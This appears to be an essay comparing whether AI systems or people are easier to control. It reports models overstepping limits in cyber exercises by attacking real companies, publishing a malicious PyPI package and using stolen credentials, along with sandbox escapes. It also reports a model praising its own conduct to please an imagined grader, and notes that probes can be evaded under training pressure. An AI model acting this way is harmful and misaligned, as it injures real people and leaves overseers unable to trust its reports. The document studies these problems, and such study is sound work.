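Anthropic also found that a version of Mythos 5 increasingly represented an imagined grader as it trained on certain programming tasks. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer cases than the descriptions did. When researchers weakened the representation of the grader, the model was less likely to announce that it had followed instructions or to praise its own conduct, and its reward fell. Training had taught the model to say these things partly for the grader, though nobody had asked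 for this.

The company sometimes repaired training tasks because of what it saw in activations, but it never used the probe scores as a reward. If it had, gradient descent could have lowered the scores by changing how the model represents its misbehaviour so that the probes miss it. So a developer who uses write access to remove a warning sign may no longer be able to detect the problem through read access.

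### The incidents of 2026

In four incidents, Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had written in the prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. As Anthropic describes the incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public store for most software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the system was real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

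Other organisations had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted actions and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. InfoQ (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox during a benchmark and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

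Anthropic's investigation used the advantages that Pope had described. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record, changed the evidence in front of it and watched what it did next, which nobody could do with a person. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not change its behaviour much. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

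But Anthropic also searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning that let Mythos 5 treat the internet as a simulation. It found no definite cause, even though it had every weight and could search hundreds of millions of records. Its monitors for written reasoning would have missed the incident because they would have accepted as true the model's repeated statements that nothing was real. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

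Anthropic notes that the models pursued only the tasks they had been given, that they ran without the safeguards in its products, and that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. A similar event is therefore less likely in ordinary use. Isolation and safeguards control models through barriers and filters, which people also use to control one another.

### What a fair comparison with people would need

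None of these rates shows whether AI is easier to control than people, because nobody in these tests gave people the same tasks. Existing studies of people measure other behavior, such as lying for money. In many experiments, a person rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Johannes Abeler and colleagues combined 90 such studies in 2019 and found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each point earned a euro, honest reports would average 3.50 euros and always reporting a six would earn 6, so people would average about 4.10. This can't be compared with Astra's 0.8%, because lying about a die that nobody else can see is a different temptation from exploiting a loophole in a programming task.

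Nils Köbis and colleagues came closer to a fair test in 2025. People wrote instructions for an agent, either a person or a language model, who would report die rolls for them, and they earned more if the agent reported higher numbers. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, the models obeyed far more often than the human agents did. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it.

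The models were easier to control than the people in the sense that they did what the person instructing them wanted, as Pope had predicted when he worried about an extremely loyal workforce. But if the operator is the organisation that runs the experiment and wants honest reports, the people were easier to control. The models in that study were older than those in the sandbox tests.

A fair comparison for Siren would put system administrators in the same weakened sandboxes, with the same maintenance tasks and urgent messages. The administrators and models would need the same written rules, since six rules changed the models' behaviour so much. Judges would have to decide what counts as misuse without knowing whether a person or a model had done it. The pressures would be harder to match because, unlike models, administrators have jobs they may fear losing. Administrators might also suspect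 a test, and hiding the experiment in their ordinary work would raise ethical problems.

Finding enough participants is another difficulty. A researcher can run a fresh copy of a model in every scenario, but an administrator who has found one planted credential will look out for the next. To have a good chance of telling a misuse rate of 1% from one of 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 trials in each group, which could mean hiring 2,300 administrators. They would also have to decide which people and which models to compare. Vetted bank staff may differ from the general public as much as Astra differs from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

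Pope and Belrose's claim is also about how well people can correct a system, so one round of tests would not be enough. Researchers would have to try to correct both groups, for example by giving the administrators a course and the model further training, and then retest both in scenarios that neither the course nor the training had covered.
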